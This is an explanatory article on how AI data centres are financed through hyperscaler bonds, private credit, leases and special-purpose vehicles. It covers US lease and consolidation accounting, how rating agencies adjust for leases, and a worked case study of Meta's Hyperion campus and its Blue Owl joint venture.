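# Borrowing for AI data centres through private credit, leases and special-purpose vehicles

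## How AI data centres are paid for

An AI data centre is a building full of chips that train and run AI models. The technology companies behind most of these centres used to pay for them out of their own earnings. They still do in large part, but since 2025 they have also borrowed heavily, and much of the borrowing is in another company's name, such as a landlord's or a joint venture's. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

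### What the money buys

As a rule of thumb, the physical structure accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the IT equipment for the other three quarters. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the bank for central banks, uses this split. The site also needs land, cooling and a lot of electricity, which can require a new substation or even a power plant next door.

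A data centre's building and grid connection last for decades, much longer than its chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, writes in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster models displace GPUs every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. A displaced chip can still be rented out at a lower price, but a lender who takes chips as security has to get the money back quickly, while a lender to the building can wait longer. The building is also a fairly specialised asset, since few tenants other than computing companies need that much power and cooling in one place.

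### Who borrows and who lends

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the five largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that rent out AI computing power and have no large older business to support their debts. Developers build, own and lease out data centres. AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make the models and rent much of their computing power. One campus can involve several of these companies. For example, a developer may lease it to a hyperscaler, which uses fees from an AI laboratory to help cover the rent.

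Any of them can raise money as equity or debt. Equity is the owners' money, which earns whatever profit is left over and takes the first losses. Debt has to be repaid with interest whether or not there is a profit. The debt can be a loan, which the borrower negotiates with one or more lenders, or a bond, which is divided into small pieces that investors can buy and trade.

Credit risk is the risk that the borrower doesn't pay. Rating agencies grade it, and the main division is between "investment grade" borrowers and riskier ones, whose bonds are called "high yield" because investors want more interest for holding them. In October 2026 some US data-centre developers were offering as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and up to 10% on high-yield ones, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese market report. CoreWeave's high-yield bonds sold off sharply that month.

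A lender also cares about recourse, the right to claim repayment from a company other than the borrower. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate legal company set up to own particular assets, such as a single campus, and to borrow against them. If the vehicle fails, its lenders can take the campus, but they can't pursue the vehicle's owners or its tenant unless those companies have signed an agreement that allows it.

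The tenant has usually signed a lease, agreeing to pay rent for a set period. It owes the landlord's lenders nothing, but they depend on the rent it pays the landlord. So a developer with little money of its own can borrow a great deal once a company like Microsoft has agreed to be the tenant.

Banks lend to data centre construction projects and to the funds and vehicles that do their own lending. Insurers and pension funds also lend, because they have obligations stretching over decades and want assets that pay a steady income for as long. Private credit is lending by funds, insurers and other non-banks through negotiated deals outside the public bond market. Aldasoro and colleagues report that the specialised funds at its centre managed around $100 billion in 2010 and now manage over $2.2 trillion. Most of these funds lock in their investors' money for four to eight years and hold each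 loan until it falls due. They can also agree to unusual terms, which helps when the loan is for a half-built campus that doesn't yet have power.

### Why cash flow no longer covers it

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in after running costs and before investment. For years the hyperscalers' operating cash flow was large enough to pay for nearly everything they built. The fund manager Vanguard compiled the figures below for the five companies from Bloomberg data, and Chief Investment Officer published them in *By the Numbers*.

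| Year | Capital spending | Bonds sold | Share of US investment-grade bond supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | $50bn | 4% |
| 2021 | $131bn | $41.7bn | 4% |
| 2022 | $159bn | $47.9bn | 6% |
| 2023 | $154bn | $17.2bn | 2% |
| 2024 | $241bn | $20.1bn | 2% |
| 2025 | $416bn | $93.3bn | 6% |
| 2026 | $777bn (full-year forecast) | $132bn (to 31 July) | 11% (to 31 July) |

Analysts expect capital spending to reach $1.08 trillion in 2027 and then stay at about $1.15 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

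In 2023 capital spending took 40% of the five companies' operating cash flow. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) reports that in May 2026 PIMCO, a large bond investor, put the share at 94% for both 2026 and 2027. Dividends, share buybacks and maturing debts have to come out of the same cash. PIMCO used forecasts of nearly $690 billion of spending in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027, which analysts had raised considerably by the end of July. Its ratio implies operating cash flow of roughly $730 billion for 2026. Spending of $777 billion would exceed that, unless the cash-flow forecasts have risen too, which they may have, since these businesses are growing.

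The hyperscalers do not appear to be short of money. PIMCO's analysts also found that four of the five had barely any debt once their cash was subtracted. *AI Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, attributes about 89% of the capital spending of a group of seven companies to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta; the other three are Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom. Most AI investment therefore comes from companies with very large and profitable older businesses.

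Such companies could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues think this would be slow and expensive at present, because AI share prices swing a lot, big sales are possible only for short periods, and new shares dilute the existing owners. Debt spreads the cost over the years in which the data centre brings in revenue.

The most visible debt is the hyperscalers' own bonds. They sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025 according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and about $120 billion according to Hepp, so Vanguard's figure of $93.3 billion evidently covers fewer bonds. For 2026, Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, counted $228.8 billion up to 8 October, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). By late November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave a range of $228 billion to $296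 billion. The Bank of England expects the full-year total to exceed $305 billion, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Developers also sell bonds. According to 金融界, they and the hyperscalers had together sold nearly $368 billion by late October 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy but ahead of France. The sixfold rise is a little misleading because the earlier date falls just before the surge in borrowing. It implies that the two groups had sold only about $60 billion by late October 2025, but the hyperscalers alone ended that year above or close to $100 billion, so the surge must have started in the last two months of the year.

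The Federal Reserve's $680 billion figure is broader still, covering debt tied to advanced computing whoever the borrower is. That debt makes up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies have issued this year, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England's corresponding share is 8%, but it counts hyperscalers alone and measures them against all investment-grade companies. EconoTimes explains that the Fed's total includes public bonds and the kind of private bond that US rules allow large institutions to trade among themselves, but not placements that a borrower negotiates privately under a different exemption. The total therefore leaves out a good deal of private credit.

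Hepp tries to add up the debt that finances AI data centres in the Chicago Booth article and the working paper behind it. He finds about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds outstanding, $250 billion of finance for particular projects and data centres, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and other assets. He also includes about $200 billion of private credit, which he describes as his own estimate rather than an observed total. Hyperscaler bonds make up only about half of the debt on these figures.

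### One campus, three ways to pay

Suppose a hyperscaler wants a campus whose land, buildings, cooling and power supply cost $10 billion. The chips would cost another $30 billion by the rule of thumb, but we can ignore them because the company buys them itself in every version. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A company can pay for a data-centre campus by selling its own bonds. If it sells $10 billion of bonds at 6%, it owes $600 million of interest a year and must repay the $10 billion when the bonds mature. The bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so it must pay them from other income, such as advertising or software sales, even if the campus stands empty. Once the campus is built, the company's published accounts show an extra $10 billion of both property and debt.

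**By leasing from a developer.** The developer puts in $2 billion of equity, borrows $8 billion at 7%, and builds the same campus. The hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $1.1 billion a year and pays the running costs. To pay the interest and clear the loan over those 15 years the developer needs about $880 million a year, which leaves it some $220 million. (A real construction loan falls due much sooner, and the developer then has to find a new one.)

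Here the developer owes the lenders, and the hyperscaler owes the developer $16.5 billion of rent over the life of the lease. During construction, the hyperscaler's balance sheet shows no liability for that rent. The rent appears in the notes to the accounts, usually as part of a single total for all leases that have not yet commenced. Once the hyperscaler takes over the building, its balance sheet normally shows a lease liability of less than $16.5 billion, on a separate line from its bonds. The developer's $8 billion loan never appears in the hyperscaler's accounts. If demand for AI collapses in year five, the hyperscaler still has ten years of rent to pay, and the developer's lenders are safe for as long as it pays.

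The hyperscaler and an investment fund set up a **jointly owned special-purpose vehicle**. The fund contributes $1.6 billion for 80% of the equity, the hyperscaler contributes $400 million for the other 20%, and the vehicle borrows $8 billion from private credit funds and insurers. The vehicle then builds the campus and leases it to the hyperscaler. BIS describes this as a common pattern, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has the same 80–20 split.

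The vehicle owes the debt, and its lenders have a claim on the campus and the rent. They can pursue the hyperscaler only for what it has agreed to in contracts, but those commitments can still be large. Suppose the hyperscaler wants to be free to leave, so it signs a lease of only four years with the right to renew. Four years' rent is $4.4 billion, and no cautious lender would advance $8 billion against it. The hyperscaler therefore adds a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when it leaves. The lenders then have something close to a large technology company's credit behind their loan, even though that company never borrowed from them.

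The hyperscaler's accounts would show a $400 million investment, a lease liability once the lease has begun, and a description of the guarantee in the notes. The $8 billion would appear there only if the company controlled the vehicle and so had to consolidate it, which means including the vehicle's assets and debts in its own accounts.

In this example the vehicle pays one percentage point more than the hyperscaler would have paid on its own bonds, or $80 million in the first year, and the rent has to cover it. In return, the company's balance sheet looks better. The Fed, as quoted by Lichtenberg, says arrangements like these let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets". The company can also transfer some real risk. A hyperscaler with a four-year lease and no guarantee could move out in year five and leave the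 fund and the lenders with the campus. With a firm 15-year lease, it keeps most of the risk it would have had as the owner, and the case for counting the rent as debt is much stronger.

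## When a data-centre lease counts as debt

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability when it can start using the property. The liability covers rent only for the years the tenant has committed to or is almost sure to stay for. AI data centres take years to build, and their tenants increasingly want the right to leave early, so a lot of promised or likely rent stays off the balance sheet.

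These rules were meant to make companies' lease commitments more visible. For decades a company could rent a building and report the commitment only in the notes to its accounts, provided the deal didn't look too much like a purchase. *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016), published by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), cites a 2005 estimate by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that public companies had about $1.25 trillion of leases off their balance sheets. The IASB writes the accounting rules for much of the world outside the US. In the US, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) introduced a standard called ASC 842, which requires companies to put nearly every lease of more than a year on the balance sheet once it starts.

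### From signing to handover

Suppose that in 2026 a hyperscaler signs a lease on a campus that a developer will finish in 2029. The rent is $1 billion a year for four years, and the hyperscaler may renew four times, for up to 20 years in all.

A company's accountants first have to decide whether a data-centre contract is a lease, which depends on whether the company will control the use of a particular asset. Companies report such contracts differently. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026) compares two payments companies, PayPal, which includes data centres among its leases, and Block, which reports the cost of third-party data centres as product development.

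Signing a lease gives both sides enforceable rights and obligations, but the tenant records nothing at that point. It has to describe the lease in the notes to its financial statements only if those rights and obligations are significant, according to *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* in Deloitte's guide to ASC 842. Most hyperscalers give the total rent and a range of starting dates. According to the blogger Sean's *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (2026), Microsoft's leases will start between its fiscal years 2027 and 2034, and Meta's between late 2026 and 2036. Some of this rent could therefore stay in the notes for another ten years.

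There is an exception for leases that become loss-making before handover. If demand for AI collapsed in 2027 and the rent was more than the hyperscaler could hope to earn from the campus, the company would have to consider recording a loss without waiting for handover. ASC 842 doesn't specify when to record such a loss, so the general rules on contingencies would apply.

A tenant that controls a building during construction may also have to record the unfinished building as its own property. Deloitte's *11.3 Lessee's Involvement in Construction Before Lease Commencement (Build-to-Suit Arrangements)* lists signs of control, such as having the right to buy the half-built campus or owning both the land and the building. Designing the building, managing the construction or paying for cost overruns isn't enough. In one of Deloitte's examples, a landlord contributes up to $50 million to a new headquarters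 and the tenant bears the risk of any excess, but the tenant doesn't have to record the building.

The previous US standard based the accounting on who carried the construction risk, which often put the building on the tenant's books. A hyperscaler can now keep a campus off its balance sheet even if it designs the campus to its own specification and bears much of the construction risk.

The lease commences when the landlord makes the property available, even if no rent is due yet. If the landlord hands over the campus in March 2029 so that the hyperscaler can install its equipment, and charges rent from July, the accounting starts in March. A campus with several buildings can have several commencement dates, in which case the hyperscaler records the liability in stages.

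### Putting a number on the rent

At commencement the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of the unpaid rent. This is the sum that, if the company invested it today at a given interest rate, would be just enough to pay each year's rent on time. With rent R in each year, an interest rate r and n years that count, the formula is:

Liability = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … + Rₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

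If the rent is the same every year, this simplifies to R × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r. With $1 billion due at the end of each year and a 5% discount rate, four years of rent have a present value of about $3.5 billion, and 20 years about $12.5 billion. The tenant also records its right to use the campus as an asset of roughly the same size.

| Date | Liability if only the first four years count | Liability if all 20 years count |
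|---|---|---|
| Signing and construction, 2026–2029 | nothing | nothing |
| Commencement | $3.5bn | $12.5bn |
| After one year's rent | $2.7bn | $12.1bn |
| After two | $1.9bn | $11.7bn |
| After three | $1.0bn | $11.3bn |
| After four, if the tenant leaves | nothing | not applicable |
| After four, if the tenant renews for four more years | $3.5bn | $10.8bn |

A company that records a lease four years at a time and renews at every opportunity will pay $20 billion in rent in total. If it commits to each renewal no more than a year ahead, its balance sheet will never show much more than $4 billion of that rent as a liability at once.

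The size of the liability also depends on the interest rate used to discount the rent. A tenant uses the rate implicit in the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise the rate at which it could borrow against security for a similar period. Oddly, a weaker company that has to pay 7% would record only $10.6 billion for the same 20 years of rent. The liability excludes rent that varies with the tenant's sales. Deloitte gives the example of a tenant that pays 2% of its sales and no fixed rent, and so records no lease liability.

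The firm 15-year lease in the earlier example, at $1.1 billion a year, would start as a liability of about $10.7 billion, discounted at the hyperscaler's 6% borrowing cost. The campus cost $10 billion, so once the lease has begun, the company looks about as indebted as if it had sold bonds and built the campus itself.

### Will the tenant renew?

The choice between $3.5 billion and $12.5 billion depends on whether the tenant is "reasonably certain" to extend the lease. Deloitte's *5.2 Lease Term* defines the lease term as the years the tenant can't cancel, plus any extension that the tenant is reasonably certain to take up or that the landlord can impose. Accountants read "reasonably certain" as a high bar. David Gonzales and Alastair Drake, accounting analysts at the rating agency Moody's, put it at a probability of more than 70%. Their 2026 report, *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease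 commitments may understate economic risk*, is the main source for the argument over these leases.

The test is all or nothing. Suppose the hyperscaler sees a 65% chance of staying for the full 20 years and a 35% chance of leaving after four. The probability-weighted cost is about $9.3 billion in present value, but the company records $3.5 billion.

To decide whether a renewal is reasonably certain, the company has to consider its economic incentives, including whether the rent after renewal will be below the market rate, how much moving would cost, and whether the property is specialised or important to the business. Deloitte expects that a tenant will rarely abandon improvements that still have a lot of value, so a company that has spent heavily on fitting out a building should normally count the renewal period in the lease term. This seems to apply to data centres, which are specialised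 and which tenants fill with expensive equipment.

But Gonzales and Drake give the key equipment a useful life of only four to six years, so chips installed in 2029 will be close to worn out, or at least outdated, when the lease first comes up for renewal in 2033. At that point the hyperscaler has relatively little to lose by leaving. If it stays, it has to buy new chips, which would cost roughly $30 billion for a $10 billion campus. Renewing the lease is then the smaller part of an investment decision that nobody can make with confidence years in advance.

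This is also why hyperscalers want shorter leases. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. IFR, a capital-markets publication, reports initial terms as short as four years and attributes them to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete and doubts about whether AI will be profitable. The change is far from universal. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, quotes an industry speaker who still calls 15 years standard, and Alphabet's leases that had yet to start in late 2025 had terms of one to 25 years.

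A company can honestly leave out the renewals because it doesn't owe the later rent, and Gonzales and Drake accept that it can justify doing so. If AI disappoints, the hyperscaler in the example can leave in 2033 and pay nothing more, and $3.5 billion will have been the right figure. It will pay the full 20 years of rent only if it still wants the campus, presumably because the campus is making money.

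But such a lease often comes with a residual value guarantee, which can leave the tenant with a large bill if it does not renew. If the likely bill is big enough to force the tenant to renew, the rules require it to count the renewal years. Otherwise, Gonzales and Drake point out, a company that thinks renewal is likely but not reasonably certain can leave both the later rent and the guarantee out of its liabilities.

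### Operating and finance leases

US rules also divide leases into finance leases, which resemble buying the asset with a loan, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. FinQuery, a company that sells accounting software, lists five tests, and meeting any of them makes a lease a finance lease:

- The tenant becomes the owner.
- The tenant has an option to buy and is reasonably certain to use it.
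- The lease covers the major part of the asset's economic life.
- The present value of the payments amounts to substantially all of the asset's value.
- The asset is so specialised that the landlord will have no other use for it when the lease ends.

The judgement about renewals can therefore change the type of lease as well as the size of the liability. If the campus in the example is worth $10 billion, four years of rent have a present value of about a third of that, which suggests an operating lease. Twenty years of rent have a present value of more than $10 billion, so the lease would be a finance lease.

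Both types of lease go on the balance sheet, but companies have to report them separately. The FASB regards a finance lease liability as equivalent to debt, and bankruptcy courts generally treat it that way too, according to Deloitte's *14.2 Lessee*. An operating lease liability isn't treated this way, so a large operating lease is less likely than a finance lease to push a company over a debt limit in its loan agreements. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers still owed $202 billion in rent on operating leases that had begun, and $105 billion on finance leases, before discounting.

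The lease's classification also affects the yearly expense. If the 20-year lease is an operating lease, the hyperscaler reports a level expense of $1 billion a year. If it is a finance lease, the company reports interest on the liability and, separately, a gradual write-down of the asset, which together fall from about $1.25 billion in the first year to about $0.67 billion in the last. The total is $20 billion either way. The first year's cash payment is $1 billion in both cases, but under a finance lease the company classes about $380 million of it as repayment of borrowing, so its reported operating cash flow is higher by that amount.

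Under the international standard, IFRS 16, tenants account for practically all leases of more than a year the way US rules treat finance leases, according to Deloitte's *Appendix B — Differences Between U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards*. A company that reports under IFRS would therefore show the higher early costs even on a four-year lease.

However, applying IFRS 16 would bring little of the missing rent onto the balance sheet. It too recognises the liability only when the lease starts, and the FASB chose the phrase "reasonably certain" to match the international wording. The hyperscaler in the example would still record nothing until 2029, when it could still record $3.5 billion.

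### What the rating agencies add

Rating agencies calculate their own measure of what a company owes, called adjusted debt. They add leases and other debt-like obligations to reported borrowing, so the distinction between operating and finance leases matters less to them.

Moody's adds leases to debt as a standard adjustment once they start, and counts the rent as part of interest expense. Gonzales and Drake expect a large increase in adjusted debt as the new data centres open. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers had signed leases worth $662 billion that had not yet started, equal to 113% of their adjusted debt at the time. The two analysts note that this percentage is too high as a forecast because the rent is undiscounted. In the worked example, discounting reduces a four-year commitment by 11% and a 20-year one by 38%.

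The standard adjustment starts from the company's own figure, so if the company leaves out the renewals, the adjustment does too. Gonzales and Drake therefore say that Moody's may add a further amount when the reported liability looks too low, to cover a likely renewal, a likely payment under a guarantee, or both. For the campus in the example, counting all the renewals would add roughly $9 billion. IFR expects this warning to make many hyperscalers hesitate, since a short lease is less attractive if it hurts the company's rating anyway.

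The warning does not seem to have led to a general change of method so far. In September 2026 Moody's published a broader count that includes purchase commitments and guarantees as well as leases, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). The count covers obligations outside the balance sheet and does not redefine debt.

S&P, another large rating agency, already counts leases that have not yet started, at least for Oracle. In July 2026 it cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that S&P's debt calculation included $260 billion of leases due to start between Oracle's fiscal years 2027 and 2029, along with some purchase obligations. S&P forecasts that Oracle's adjusted debt in fiscal 2027 will be around 4.5 times its EBITDA, or yearly profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. That is above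 the limit of 4 that S&P had set for the previous rating.

S&P is very unlikely to have counted the $260 billion in full. According to Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*, Oracle also has about $117 billion of dollar bonds that are large and standard enough for the main bond indices. Together these make $377 billion, so a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.5 would require EBITDA of about $84 billion, which is implausible for a company of Oracle's size. S&P probably discounts the leases, adds them as they start, or does both.

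Even so, lease commitments now count towards the limits beyond which a company risks a downgrade. Nangle reports that Microsoft would put its AAA rating at risk if its debt, leases and similar commitments exceeded about one year's EBITDA, while Oracle can go to 4.5 times before S&P would consider cutting it to junk. Alphabet has the most room. Amazon looks on course to breach its limit by 2027 unless its earnings rise or its spending slows. However, a committee decides the ratings and doesn't have to follow the ratio. Jones (2026) reports in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* that S&P's lead analyst for the sector saw no need in October to change any ratings for now, even though the agency thinks the companies probably have more AI-related liabilities than anyone has yet identified.

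KBRA finds that six of the seven companies it follows have debt, including leases, below 1.5 times earnings. It also argues against adding all commitments together, because a fixed rent, a contract for computing capacity and a guarantee that may never cost anything carry different risks. This seems right to me for leases. I would count the four years of fixed rent as debt and estimate the sixteen optional years separately.

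### Are the companies hiding debt?

Some reporting treats these leases as concealment. Oninvest's *Hyperscalers are hiding some debt in reporting, Moody's has found out* makes the charge in its title, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, calls the unrecorded leases a "hidden obligation". Gonzales rejected this reading of his own figures, telling Lichtenberg that the hyperscalers hadn't avoided a liability through the structure of the deals: "they have not yet received the services to trigger this liability".

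Gonzales's argument is stronger for leases that haven't started. The developer still has to deliver a working data centre, and the tenant will record the rent when it does. Moody's could add up the totals because the companies publish them.

The timing still makes companies harder to compare, because bonds count as debt immediately and a lease may not count for three years. Part of that gap reflects a real difference, since the developer is responsible for building and financing the campus. But the tenant is just as firmly committed during those three years as afterwards.

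The notes also take some work to use. Sean finds that Microsoft puts the figure below its table of lease payments, Meta puts it in a separate note on commitments, and Amazon gives it as a line in a table. The figures can also change quickly. Alphabet's rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025. The leases in that total start between 2025 and 2031 and run for one to 25 years, so an outsider couldn't calculate its present value with any precision.

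Gonzales's reply doesn't cover the renewals, which can stay off the balance sheet even after the tenant has started using the campus. In their own report, he and Drake warn that the recorded liability may then be too low. The better criticism is that the rules allow a likely cost of several billion dollars to appear as zero, and that readers get too little information to make their own estimate. "Hiding" is too strong a word when a company discloses its renewal options and applies the test properly.

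The FASB opened a research project on data infrastructure and private credit in April 2026 to help it decide whether to take up new rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026). In May, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said the agency's staff were getting many questions about data-centre financing and called for clear disclosure, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026). She wants investors to be able to see how all the parts of a single transaction fit together.

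## How a vehicle's debt stays off the tenant's books: Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building a data-centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Under a deal that Meta (2025) announced in October 2025, a joint venture between Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns the campus, and Meta will rent all of it. Meta manages the construction, will manage the finished buildings, and has guaranteed much of their value for the first 16 years of operation.

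A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed about $27 billion for the project, and none of it counts as debt in Meta's accounts. The sum is large even for Meta, whose own bonds totalled $58.75 billion at the end of March 2026. Lease rules keep most of the future rent off Meta's balance sheet, while the campus and the borrowing are left off because Meta has concluded that it does not control the venture.

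### The consolidation test

A company normally consolidates any business in which it holds most of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a special-purpose vehicle, because contracts settle most of what it will do before it starts operating. The vehicle may have one tenant, no staff and very little equity, so its shareholders have few decisions to make.

US accounting rules therefore include a second test, in a standard called ASC 810, for what they call variable interest entities. Broadly, a vehicle falls into this category if its owners have put in too little equity to carry its risks, or if they lack the usual powers of owners or have protection from the usual losses. A "variable interest" is a stake whose value moves with the vehicle's fortunes, such as shares or a guarantee. A company with such a stake has to consolidate the vehicle if both of these are true:

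- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to gains, that could be significant to the vehicle.

A company that could lose billions of dollars but lacks the power doesn't consolidate.

The test goes back to Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. At the time, a company could leave a special-purpose vehicle off its books if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the vehicle's assets. Enron used such vehicles to hide debts and bad investments, and its finance chief ran some of them. In November 2001 it admitted that it should have consolidated several, which added more than $600 million to its reported debt for 2000.

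The FASB replaced the 3% rule in 2003. Under the new rule, a company had to consolidate a vehicle if it stood to bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains. Some banks then designed vehicles around that calculation. After the 2008 financial crisis, the FASB switched to the present test, which also requires the company to have power over the vehicle.

Under the 2003 rule, Meta would have had to estimate how much of the Hyperion venture's expected losses its guarantee covers, which could easily have been more than half. Under the present rule, Meta's share of the losses only has to be significant, which it clearly is, so the argument is about whether Meta has power over the venture.

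### Who owns the campus and who owes the debt

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they have agreed to pay for the project in the same proportions. The total of about $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta then took out about $3 billion. For Blue Owl's funds to end up with 80% and Meta with 20%, the partners must have valued Meta's contribution at about $4.75 billion. Taking out $3 billion would then leave Meta with $1.75 billion, a fifth of the remaining $8.75 billion. Meta recorded its stake at a similar $1.83 billion in its accounts at the end of 2025. Meta therefore recovered well over half of its contribution more than three years before the campus was due to open.

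Accounts differ on the role of Beignet Investor, the borrower. The blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, describes it as the joint venture, with Meta as a 20% owner. But Meta, in its announcement, counts the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised. In a similar deal that Meta has since made with the investment firm BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, Quartz (2026) describes the borrower as a holding company tied to BlackRock's 80% stake. Beignet probably has the same role for Blue Owl, in which case it would own 80% of the venture and repay its lenders from its 80% share of the venture's income.

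Beignet borrowed by selling notes, a type of bond, privately to a small group of large investors. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) gives the size of the debt as $27.3 billion and the campus's capacity as 2.064 gigawatts. The A+ rating is one notch below Meta's own, and no other agency rated the notes.

MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026) has more detail, but it is an unsigned compilation that relies partly on a satirical blog, so its figures need checking against other sources. It lists $27.294 billion of debt at 6.581% interest, with final repayment due on 30 May 2049. findvalue23 also gives a rate of 6.58%. CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* confirms the repayment month but gives a rate of 6.681%, apparently a one-digit error. The bond manager PIMCO was the anchor lender, according to PE Insights' *Blue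 Owl and Meta close record $30bn financing for AI data centre*. MTS puts PIMCO's share at about $18 billion and BlackRock's at more than $3 billion.

Beignet borrowed $27.3 billion to pay for 80% of a $27 billion project, a share that comes to only $21.6 billion. The extra borrowing is probably to cover interest. The notes cost about $1.8 billion a year, and Meta's rent doesn't start until June 2029, so Beignet needs roughly $6.5 billion to pay its lenders until then. That brings the total to about $28 billion before fees and reserves. PE Insights reports that $2.5 billion of equity came with the debt, which would make nearly $30 billion available.

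Meta carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23's summary of S&P's rating report, Meta has to cover any costs above 105% of the budget. If the campus cost $30 billion, the venture would absorb the first $1.35 billion of the overrun and Meta would pay the remaining $1.65 billion. If the buildings are late, Meta still has to pay full rent from 1 June 2029, but it gets credits that it recovers gradually. As explained earlier, neither obligation is enough to make a tenant the owner of an unfinished building under US lease rules.

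### Rent and debt service

Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years, or about $3.08 billion a year. It can then renew four years at a time, up to 20 years in total. If the rent never changed and Meta stayed to the end, it would pay about $62 billion.

The venture's rent has to cover debt service, meaning the interest on Beignet's notes plus the gradual repayment of the amount borrowed. The repayment schedule isn't public, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that Beignet pays only interest until June 2029 and then clears the debt in 20 equal annual payments. With a debt D, an interest rate r and n years, each payment is:

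Annual payment = D × r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

This comes to about $2.5 billion for $27.3 billion at 6.581% over 20 years. MTS estimates slightly less, $2.3 billion to $2.4 billion, because it spreads the repayments over the whole life of the notes, including the years before rent begins.

If all the rent were available to the lenders, it would cover the payments about 1.2 times, assuming Meta pays the running costs separately. But if Beignet receives only 80% of the rent, it gets $2.46 billion a year, just short of the payments. MTS reports a ratio of about 1.12, apparently from S&P's analysis. The 80% share and the 1.12 ratio can both be right if the repayments start small and grow with the rent.

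The margin is thin on any of these figures. MTS notes that lenders to a power plant without long-term customers usually want cover of 1.4 or 1.5. Hyperion's lenders can accept less because the tenant is Meta, which made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the whole debt.

Meta's promise to pay rent ends after four years, though, and Beignet will have repaid little of the debt by then. With equal payments, it would still owe about $24 billion in June 2033.

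### The guarantee

To protect the lenders after the first four years, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it owes:

Payment = max(0, threshold − market value)

The threshold is an agreed amount that starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. If the campus is worth more than the threshold when Meta leaves, Meta owes nothing. Each building has its own lease and threshold, so Meta could leave part of the campus, but it is simpler to treat the campus as one property.

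Suppose that the threshold has fallen to $25 billion by June 2033, when the first four years end, and that Beignet owes $24 billion. The threshold and the market values below are invented.

| Meta's decision in 2033 | Campus is worth | Guarantee payment | Further rent to 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew for four years | any amount | nothing | $12.3bn |
| Leave | $35bn | nothing | nothing |
| Leave | $10bn | $15bn | nothing |

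If Meta renews, as everyone involved presumably expects, its rent keeps servicing the notes and the guarantee stays in place for the next renewal decision, in 2037.

Meta might leave a campus worth $35 billion if its own plans had changed but other companies badly needed computing power. Blue Owl's 80% stake would then be worth $28 billion, enough to repay the notes with $4 billion left over. Meta would have paid four years' rent, and its 20% stake would be worth $7 billion.

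A campus worth only $10 billion would probably mean that demand for AI had collapsed. Meta would pay $15 billion on top of the $12.3 billion of rent it had already paid. Together with the value of the campus, the $15 billion payment would bring the venture's resources to $25 billion, slightly more than Beignet owes. The lenders would get all their money back only if the venture then passed on more than Blue Owl's usual 80%. Meta's published description of the guarantee doesn't cover that point, but the high rating suggests that the contracts do.

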